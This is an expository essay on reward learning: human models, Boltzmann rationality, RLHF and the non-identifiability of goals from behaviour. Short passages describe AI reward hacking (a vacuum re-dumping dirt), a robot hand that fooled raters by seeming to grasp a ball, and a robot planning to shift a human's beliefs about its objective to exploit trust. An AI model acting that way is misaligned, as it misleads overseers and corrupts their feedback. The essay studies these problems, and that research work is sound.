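# Should reward-learning AI model what people believe about its reward? Rationality assumptions in value learning

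## How an AI system infers goals from behaviour, and where beliefs come in

Reward learning is the study of AI systems that work out what a person wants from what the person does, says, chooses or rates. Designers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a good result in these tasks, but it is hard to turn that into a formula. Formulas that look sensible can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt out and clean it up again.

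A reward-learning system infers the goal from people's behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. This assumption is its human model. People act on what they believe as well as what they want, and some of their beliefs are about the system they are teaching. Should designers have to build systems that model those beliefs, including what the observer (the person who watches, teaches, rates or oversees the system) thinks the system's goal is? The answer depends on what "model" means here.

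### A room with a rug

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a small grid on which a robot has to get past a rug to reach a goal. In a version with invented numbers, the robot starts at the door and has to reach a table. The straight path takes four steps, two on the rug, and the path around the rug takes six.

Each square the robot can occupy is a state, and each step it can take is an action. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is by someone's goals. Suppose reaching the table adds 10 and every step subtracts 1. If the rug does not matter, the straight path scores 6 and the detour scores 4. If each rug square subtracts a further 3, the straight path drops to 0 and the detour still scores 4. A policy is a rule that specifies what the robot does in each state, or the probability of each action.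 The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, and in this room it depends only on the penalty for stepping on the rug.

Together, the states, actions, starting point, reward function and probabilities of moving from one state to the next form a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

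Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the environment from the goal. With unlimited data, a learner can find out how the environment works, but even then it cannot find out the goal unless it also assumes something about how goals and behaviour are related.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and games

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, usually demonstrations, and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. If the owner walks around the rug, the learner concludes that the rug probably matters. Jeon and colleagues point out that a demonstration carries a lot of information because the person has implicitly turned down every other path, including those that never reach the table.

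Economists have long done something very similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

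Many tasks are too hard to demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a system's behaviour instead. While a policy acts and produces recordings, a person picks the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network fits a reward function to all the choices so far. The policy trains to maximise that fitted reward. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. This method is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have since used, with variations, on the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

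Other behaviour can be evidence too. Jeon and colleagues treat a person who switches a robot off as choosing between two futures, one where the robot carries on and one where it stops. The robot can then infer that whatever it was about to do was bad.

In all of these set-ups the human supplies data and the machine draws conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this left out teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it less well than someone who explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is. The robot's goal should also be for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. They proposed the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which is determined by a parameter θ. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot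 has only a prior, a probability for each possible θ before it sees any evidence. It updates those probabilities as it watches the human act, and the updated probabilities are its "belief" in the technical sense.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. If the human ignores her effect on the robot, her best choice is two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

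More generally, making one of each and then 50 more of each is worth 51, whatever θ is, while making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ). Comparing these, and doing the same calculation for paperclips, shows that the mixed choice is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The pure expert would choose it only when θ is 1/2. So a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has good reason to choose differently from an expert working alone.

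Beliefs about the AI matter in an assistance game because the human's best move depends on what the robot currently believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief. In the game, the human can work out that belief because she sees everything the robot sees and the two have coordinated their policies in advance. Someone in a real kitchen has to guess what the robot believes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow one coordinated plan is infeasible in reality.

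Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger games solvable and allowed for a human who is not fully rational, but their method still relies on the human having full information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) replaces perfect coordination with levels of reasoning. At the first level, a human acts as if alone. At the second, a robot assumes she is acting alone. At the third, a human chooses her actions with that robot's inference in mind, and at the fourth, a robot allows for her doing so. Here too, the robot uses its own current belief in its model of the human, so the modelled human is right about what the robot believes, whereas a real teacher can be wrong.

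### The human model inside Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the textbook way to update a belief on evidence. For rewards it reads:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The left side is the probability of a reward function after the learner has seen the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to sum to 1. The middle term is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with this reward function would behave in this way. No other part of the formula can replace it. The last term is the prior.

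In the rug example, the learner might start with a 50 percent probability that the rug matters. Under its human model, people who care about the rug walk around it nine times in ten, and people who do not care do so two times in ten. If the learner then saw the owner walk around the rug, it would raise the probability that the rug matters to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent.

Now suppose the owner thinks the floorboards under the rug are loose. She would go around nine times in ten whether or not she cared about the rug, so seeing her do it leaves the probability that she cares at 50 percent. The two cases differ only in what the learner assumes she believes.

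A system that infers a reward function from behaviour needs a human model, meaning assumptions about how people's goals lead to their choices. Imitation learning comes closest to avoiding one, because it copies the person's policy without assuming that the person acts well. But it yields no reward function, so it offers little guidance in situations the person never faced. RLHF systems usually drop the prior and pick the reward function that best fits the data, but they keep the human model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that better clips are exponentially more likely to win a comparison, and that one answer in ten is random. Newer methods train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods make the same assumptions about how preferences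 arise. Even a learner that treats people as choosing at random has a human model, though it learns nothing from their choices.

So every reward learner assumes some degree of rationality, and the loose floorboards example shows that this involves an assumption about what people believe. Leaving beliefs out of the human model amounts to assuming that people's beliefs are correct, or that their errors look like random noise.

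### Four things a person can be wrong about

A belief about the floorboards is a belief about how the world works. Rawat and Rust include such beliefs in their definition of the field, in which people choose what they expect to be best, given how they think their actions affect outcomes. Trip data looks the same whether a driver avoids the ring road because they wrongly expect a jam or because they dislike ring roads.

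People can also be wrong about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the raters approved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, where raters see only part of what happened.

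A rater may have seen everything and still misjudge what the AI can do. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives will recommend the short road, and a car trained on that advice may drive off the cliff.

A person may also have beliefs about the reward the AI pursues or has learned. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) models the person as inferring the robot's reward from its actions using Bayes' rule, just as the robot infers the person's reward. The person therefore needs a "robot model" of how the robot acts given its reward, and that model can also be wrong.

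A robot can track what a person believes about its reward. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a robot teacher that represents these beliefs as particles, each one a possible set of reward weights. After each demonstration, the robot gives more probability to the particles that fit it. An AI system's model of what an observer believes about that system is called a second-order model.

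The reward a robot pursues can differ from what it has learned about that reward. In an assistance game, the robot pursues the human's reward by definition, but it acts on its current estimate of that reward, and the observer may be mistaken about the estimate. If a robot instead has a goal of its own, the observer may be mistaken about the goal itself.

The four kinds of belief can also be hard to separate. If the robot stops at the edge of the rug, its owner might conclude that its wheels cannot get over it, or that the robot has learned to stay off the rug. She would give different feedback in each case.

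### Three versions of the requirement

"The AI should model what people believe about its reward" can mean at least three things, and it helps to name them.

In the interpretation version, the learner reads feedback using P(behaviour | reward, belief) instead of P(behaviour | reward), and averages over the possible beliefs when it does not know which one the person holds. If the learner in the rug example thinks there is an even chance that the owner believes in the loose floorboards, her detour raises the probability that the rug matters to about 62 percent, between the 50 and 82 percent of the two simpler cases. Lang and Forré propose the same approach for beliefs about what the AI did, so that the learner attributes the raters' approval to the grasp they thought they saw. Beliefs about the reward can also affect feedback. An owner who is sure the robot has already learned about the rug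 stops checking its route, so she stops correcting it. A learner that ignores her belief will count her silence as approval.

The correction version also requires the learner to notice when the observer is wrong about the learner's reward and to correct the mistake. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) gives a household example. One family member teaches a robot where the cutlery goes, and a few days later another shows it where to put the mug. The first then comes back and teaches the robot where the mug goes again, not knowing that it has already learned this.

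The method involves three beliefs: what the robot has learned, what the teacher thinks the robot has learned, and the robot's estimate of what the teacher thinks. The robot compares its own belief with that estimate, then shows the teacher two examples, the better one first. It chooses the pair to correct as much of the teacher's error as possible while staying consistent with its own belief. Because the robot cannot observe the teacher's thoughts directly, its estimate assumes that she updates on her own lessons as the robot does and takes in everything the robot shows her.

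In the planning version, the observer's belief is part of the state the AI plans over. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) define this state as s = (x, θ_h, b), where x is the physical state, θ_h is the human's objective and b is the human's belief about the robot's objective. The robot predicts how each of its actions will change b and how the human will then act, so it can choose an action for its effect on b as well as for its effect on x.

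A designer can accept or reject interpretation, correction and planning separately, as existing proposals do. Lang and Forré's learner would reinterpret the raters' feedback without correcting their mistaken belief. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot corrects its teacher but takes her lessons at face value, using its model of her only to choose what to show her. The robot in Losey and Sadigh's game knows the human's objective from the start, so it has no feedback to interpret, and nothing in its reward function favours an accurate b. A designer could consistently require interpretation from every reward learner, correction only from those that people teach over weeks or months, and planning from none.

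## The standard assumption: people choose well, with random errors

Most reward learners use the same formula for P(behaviour | reward). It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

The sum Σ runs over every action the person could have taken, so the probabilities add up to 1. When the rationality parameter β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best action more reliably. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

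In the room with the rug, the straight path scores 6 and the detour 4 if the rug does not matter. A person with β = 1 then takes the detour 12 percent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about once in 400 times. If the rug does matter, the scores are 0 and 4, and the person with β = 1 walks over it less than 2 percent of the time. The model allows mistakes but makes those that lose a lot of reward rare. It also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, and most of its problems come from that assumption.

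### Routes, steps and pairs

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the formula to trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward along the trajectory)

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. One argument for the formula, explained in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that it gives the highest-entropy probabilities that match certain constraints taken from observed behaviour, and so adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the data.

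A person cannot choose a whole trajectory if chance affects where her actions lead. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the formula at each step. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, which depends partly on the person's own later choices. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes two versions. In one, the value is calculated as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on, and in the other, as if she will keep making errors at the same rate. So the standard model already includes an assumption about how well she expects to choose later. Both versions normally use the environment's real probabilities, so they also assume she is right about how the world works.

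For comparisons between two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Christiano and colleagues used a version of it for their video clips.

In all of these versions, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. As Pitis points out, we can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices alone. The value of β can be interpreted only after the designer fixes that scale.

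### Why an exponential?

One justification comes from random utility models in economics. These assume that a person misjudges the value of each option by some random amount and then picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. Econometricians derived the step-by-step version this way decades before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

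Pitis justifies Gumbel errors with a 1977 result by Yellott. When there are three or more options and the errors are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel errors ensure that the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available. This argument does not apply to comparisons between just two options, such as two clips or two chatbot answers, because any curve that rises with the value gap would meet the condition. For those comparisons, the exponential is a convenient choice, but this argument does not require it.

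Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start instead from a person who has to pay for thinking. She has a default, p₀, which gives the probabilities with which she would choose if she did not think at all. She then settles on the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

where U(x) is the value of option x. The first sum is the value she can expect. The second measures how far she has moved from her default, in units of information, and 1/β is the price per unit. The best p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). If her default favours no option, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula.

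Suppose she has two options worth 1 and 0, an even default and β = 1. Always choosing the better option would raise her expected value by 0.5, but the thinking required would subtract 0.69, so she would do better not to think. Choosing it 73 percent of the time raises her expected value by 0.23 and the thinking subtracts 0.11, which gives her the largest possible net gain.

These two accounts explain the errors people make when they misperceive their options or save effort in thinking about them. Neither describes someone who sees the options clearly, thinks hard about them and holds a false belief. Ortega and Braun's version can represent habit through p₀, but the formulas that reward learners use mostly leave p₀ out.

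### How much one choice teaches

Suppose a robot is learning whether its owner wants the cups on the top shelf or the bottom shelf. Under one candidate reward function, the top shelf is worth 1 more than the bottom, and under the other it is worth 1 less. The robot gives each a 50 percent probability, then sees the owner put a cup on the top shelf.

If β is 1, someone who prefers the top shelf would do this with probability 0.73, and someone who prefers the bottom shelf with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the robot now assigns probability 0.73 to her preferring the top shelf. If the robot assumes β is 10, the same choice raises that probability above 0.9999.

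Now suppose she would be better off with the bottom shelf, which she can reach more easily, but uses the top one for three cups because that is where the cups were in her last kitchen. At β = 1, each cup multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong reward function by e, or about 2.7, so three cups make them about 20 to 1. The robot assigns 95 percent probability to the wrong reward function because it counts one habit as three pieces of evidence. More cups would raise that probability further. A false belief, such as that the bottom shelf was damp, would have the same effect.

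The robot could include this habit in p₀, but only if someone told it about her last kitchen. If p₀ then gave the top shelf a probability of 0.9, the robot would assign the wrong reward function a probability of 0.66 after the same three cups, instead of 0.95.

### Fitting β to the person

Many designers set β to 1, either explicitly or by leaving it out. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this harms reward learning. Their simulated people moved through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the reward function gave each of four colours a value. The candidate reward functions all had the same overall size, which fixed the scale.

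The learner first collected feedback five times on each of four reward functions it already knew, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. It then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function. Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that kept β at 1 and one that had the true β. They measured regret, which is the reward a policy loses by following the inferred reward function, as a fraction of the gap between the best achievable reward and what random behaviour would earn.

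When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner with the fitted β had much lower regret than the one with β = 1, and nearly matched the one with the true β. When the people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, keeping β at 1 did little harm to the learner's behaviour, although it made the inferred rewards less accurate.

Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, as the cup example shows. If the owner puts one cup on the wrong shelf by accident, a robot that assumes β = 1 still gives the true reward function a probability of 0.27, while one that assumes β = 10 gives it less than 0.0001. Underestimating β mainly slows learning, since it takes ten correct choices at β = 1 to shift the odds as far as one does at β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot measure β well to guess low.

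They also ran a study with seven people, who saw a reward function on the screen and gave feedback as if it were their own. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the demonstrations hard on purpose by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most clearly when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

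Seven people is a small sample, and the method requires people to pursue a goal that the learner already knows. This is possible in a grid game, but Ghosal and colleagues concede that it may be difficult elsewhere. In their simulations, demonstrations taught the learner most when the person was highly reliable. At low β, a comparison teaches more, because a noisy demonstrator can act in many ways that reveal little about the reward.

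Fitting β can even help with some consistent biases. In one simulation, people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Regret averaged 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of the biases. But when the simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β did not help.

β controls how strongly people favour the better option but doesn't affect which option is better. At any positive β, the best option is also the most likely one. A person with a habit or a false belief may choose the wrong option most of the time, and then no positive β makes the true reward function fit her choices. If the robot fits β to the owner's cups, knowing that she prefers the bottom shelf, the best value is zero, and it learns nothing from her. If it fits β to her plates, for which she has no habit, β comes out high and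 the robot gives even more weight to her mistake with the cups.

Ghosal and colleagues found something similar with optimistic people. The best β changed from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on one task did not carry over. Under strong optimism, no combination of reward function and β reproduced the behaviour. The behaviour of extremely short-sighted people was easy to fit with a stable β, but every candidate reward function fitted it about equally well, so the good fit did not show which one was correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of their goals, and that inferring their values accurately requires richer models.

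### Errors that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If her reward function is already known, the standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. The model uses her past choices only as evidence about her reward function, so here they don't change its prediction.

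Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead of trajectories:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The learner uses this as its prior. When it observes an action, it raises the probability of the policies that fit that action, so after four days it predicts route A. There are infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the calculation. They trained a neural network to turn a list of random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it both for good policies and for varied ones.

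They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The task was to predict each player's next action in three kitchens. The standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games in the same kitchen, even though its only data on human play came from the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes.

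Part of that gap comes from idle moments, because most of the recorded actions were "stay" and a model could score well by predicting that nobody would move. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the standard model did better, but the other two still beat it. The policy version's top guess was right slightly less often than the imitation model's.

All these tests took the reward function as known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to improve reward learning, but they left this to future work, and the cup example suggests that the improvement is not automatic. Their formula weighs a policy by its total reward, so putting three cups on the wrong shelf counts as a loss of 3. If the owner can only pick one shelf and stick to it, a robot with β = 1 again ends up 95 percent sure of the wrong reward function. To stay at 73 percent, it would have to count her habit as a single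 decision with a value gap of 1, however many cups she puts away.

### Too many similar options

In the Boltzmann formula, the odds between two options depend only on their values. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it causes problems when some options are near-copies. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the options are guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally good, each has a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" gives all three a probability of 1/3, so "dog" becomes less likely just because a synonym for "cat" was added.

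People do not seem to choose this way. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 80 people recruited online to pick a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, but 41 percent went left. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicts that the share would stay at 47.5 percent. The result from this group of 37 people differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the paper's.

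A reward learner that ignores similarity infers too little from a demonstration when many similar routes surround the one the person took, because the formula spreads probability over all of them. It infers too much when few routes resemble the chosen one. In practice a robot cannot list every possible route and works from a random sample, so its conclusions can depend on which routes were sampled.

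Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the robot had to learn from one demonstration to keep the mug away from a laptop, their model gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model across samples of 10, 30 or 100 routes. With 300 or 1,000 routes, the two models did not differ significantly. When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations from all twelve people, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suspect that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its answer, and they do not know whether that made it more accurate.

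One remedy is to group similar options and model the choice of group first. Another is to use the default p₀. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that splitting an option into variants does not change the decision if the option's default probability is divided among them. "Cat" and "feline" would then get 1/4 each and "dog" would keep its 1/2. Either way, the designer has to know which options people regard as the same.

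### What language-model training still assumes

RLHF for language models typically uses the exponential formula in two places. The reward model uses it in the form of Bradley-Terry, which is a claim about how people choose. Developers then train the language model on that reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Pitis gives the ideal result of this training as the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(β × value). This has the same form as Ortega and Braun's formula, with the starting model as the default, but it describes how the AI should choose.

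Near-copies matter when a policy spreads its probability over many answers, but they cannot distort a single comparison, which has only two options. Pitis imagines eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A plain Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases 91 percent of the probability and the other answer 9 percent. According to Pitis, *RLHF and IIA* also shows that reward models trained under Bradley-Terry misrank answers when one kind of answer has many near-copies among the candidates. Pitis knows of no RLHF method that groups similar answers to avoid this.

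As of July 2026, Pitis still treats Bradley-Terry as the preference model of RLHF. Like Dandekar and colleagues in 2025, Pitis describes the standard published methods and does not survey what AI companies use. The assumption is still the textbook default, but it is unclear how many current models depend on it.

In its plain form, Bradley-Terry training also has no separate β for each rater or question. It uses the same reward scale for careful and hurried raters, and for questions raters can check and questions where they have to guess. Random errors largely average out over enough comparisons. But if most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident answer they wrongly believe is correct, the reward model learns it as a preference.

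## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

If raters share a mistake, a reward model can learn it as a preference and still fit the data well, and more ratings from the same people would only increase its confidence. People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they pursue it, but a learner observes only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that no amount of observation can separate people's goals from how they pursue them without further assumptions.

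They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy. It includes everything that determines how she acts on her reward function, such as her skill, habits, biases and beliefs, including any beliefs about the robot. Her policy is π = p(R), and any other pair that produces the same π is compatible with her behaviour.

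To show that more data would not solve the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner complete information about how the environment works and what the person would do in every state. Watching her would add nothing. The only remaining task is to split her policy π into a planner p and a reward function R.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.

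To prove this, let p be the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any of them.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. If the learner does not know the planner, its human model is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p, so the learner cannot compute it without P(p), the probability it gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

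They also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but tell the learner nothing useful. The owner, for example, puts her cups on the top shelf out of habit, although the bottom shelf would suit her better. She has two possible actions, and her policy is "top".

| Pair | Reward for top | Reward for bottom | How the planner chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Top, whatever the rewards are | Top |
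| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | 1 | 0 | The larger immediate reward | Top |
| Anti-greedy planner, the negative of that reward | −1 | 0 | The smaller immediate reward | Top |

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly. In the first she does not care about shelves, in the second she prefers the top one, and in the third she prefers the bottom one and always does the opposite of what she wants. These are the only possible rankings of two actions, so her behaviour rules none of them out. The third, anti-greedy pair happens to be right about her cups, but it would be wrong about her plates, which she puts on the bottom shelf because she wants them there.

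Suppose the robot now has to put a cup away itself. Reg(π, R) stands for its regret under policy π if the true reward function is R, here as a plain difference in value instead of a fraction. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. For any policy π the robot might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

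So whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. If the shelves are worth 1 and −1, choosing the wrong one gives the worst possible regret, 2. A robot that always picks the same shelf could have a regret of 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever shelf is better, and no policy can guarantee less, even if the robot knows everything the owner would ever do.

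This bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, and it does not mean that a robot with sensible assumptions would do this badly. The bound was also not really new. The NeurIPS 2018 conference accepted the paper and made its peer reviews public, and one reviewer wrote that the bound was essentially the earlier theorem and that the paper's main contribution was its result on simplicity.

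### Simple explanations can be wrong too

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat. The usual way to exclude cheats is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Take the simplest pair that fits the owner's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply p to R", turns the program for that pair into a program for her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair it would be "give 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the rest, then choose the largest". If these additions take at most c bits, then

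K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest, give or take c.

Reversing the reward function causes a similar problem. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Suppose the owner wants everything on the bottom shelf, chooses well for plates and follows her habit for cups. The reversed pair describes someone who wants everything on the top shelf, makes the worst choice for plates and follows the same habit for cups. Both people put the plates on the bottom and the cups on the top. Written as programs, the two pairs differ by two minus signs, but a robot that accepted the reversed pair would put everything on the top shelf, where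 the owner can hardly reach it.

How much this proves depends on c. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so if c were 20 bits, the inequality would still allow the degenerate pairs to be about a million times less probable than the intended one. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related problem with the submitted version and asked for an upper limit on c. The final version gives no numerical limit and requires only that c be low enough to seem reasonable.

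The inequality also allows the intended pair to be the simplest of all. The shortest program for the owner's behaviour might first compute what she wants and then apply her habits. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer versions of that program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is unlikely, though they call the claim a conjecture. The intended pair has to record how far the person falls short of her goals in every state. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of such a buyer must include the size of the error for each product. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because their regret is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, both across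 cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. Nobody has found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

These arguments make it plausible that the intended pair contains information that the behaviour does not. They do not quite show that the shortest program for the behaviour lacks that information, because that depends on how brains produce behaviour. We can therefore be more confident that simplicity cannot be relied on to find the right answer than that it favours the wrong one.

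The choice of programming language also matters. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes pages. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a built-in command for the smallest item in a list and none for the largest, the reversed pair could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short. A designer could escape the result by writing a language that expresses human goals briefly, but would need to know a lot about human goals to do so.

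Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the zero-reward pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

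### More environments

Inverse reinforcement learning already had other known ambiguities, and more varied observation can remove some of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into two kinds. Representational ambiguity is mostly harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because the two sets differ only in their units and starting point. A constant reward function also fits any behaviour, since every policy is optimal under it. Experimental ambiguity arises when an environment does not distinguish between two goals.

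The room with the rug shows how to remove experimental ambiguity. The straight path takes four steps, two of them on the rug. If the owner chooses optimally and counts each rug square as k extra steps, she crosses the rug only when the detour is more than 4 + 2k steps long. If she takes a six-step detour, the learner can infer only that k is at least 1. If the learner then moves the furniture and she takes an eight-step detour but crosses the rug to avoid a twelve-step one, k is between 2 and 4. Rugs of other sizes would narrow the range further. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of such experiments, growing logarithmically, to recover an optimal agent's reward function up to units and starting point.

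Some ambiguity remains within a single environment even when the learner knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for people who follow the Boltzmann model. With the discount factor written as γ, their behaviour stays the same if the reward function gains an extra term

Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(next state)

where Φ gives any number to each state. Along any path, what one step subtracts the next step adds back, so only the value at the starting state is left, and no choice changes. This too becomes manageable with several environments. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to states, the inferred reward function will carry over to new ones even when the learner cannot pin it down completely.

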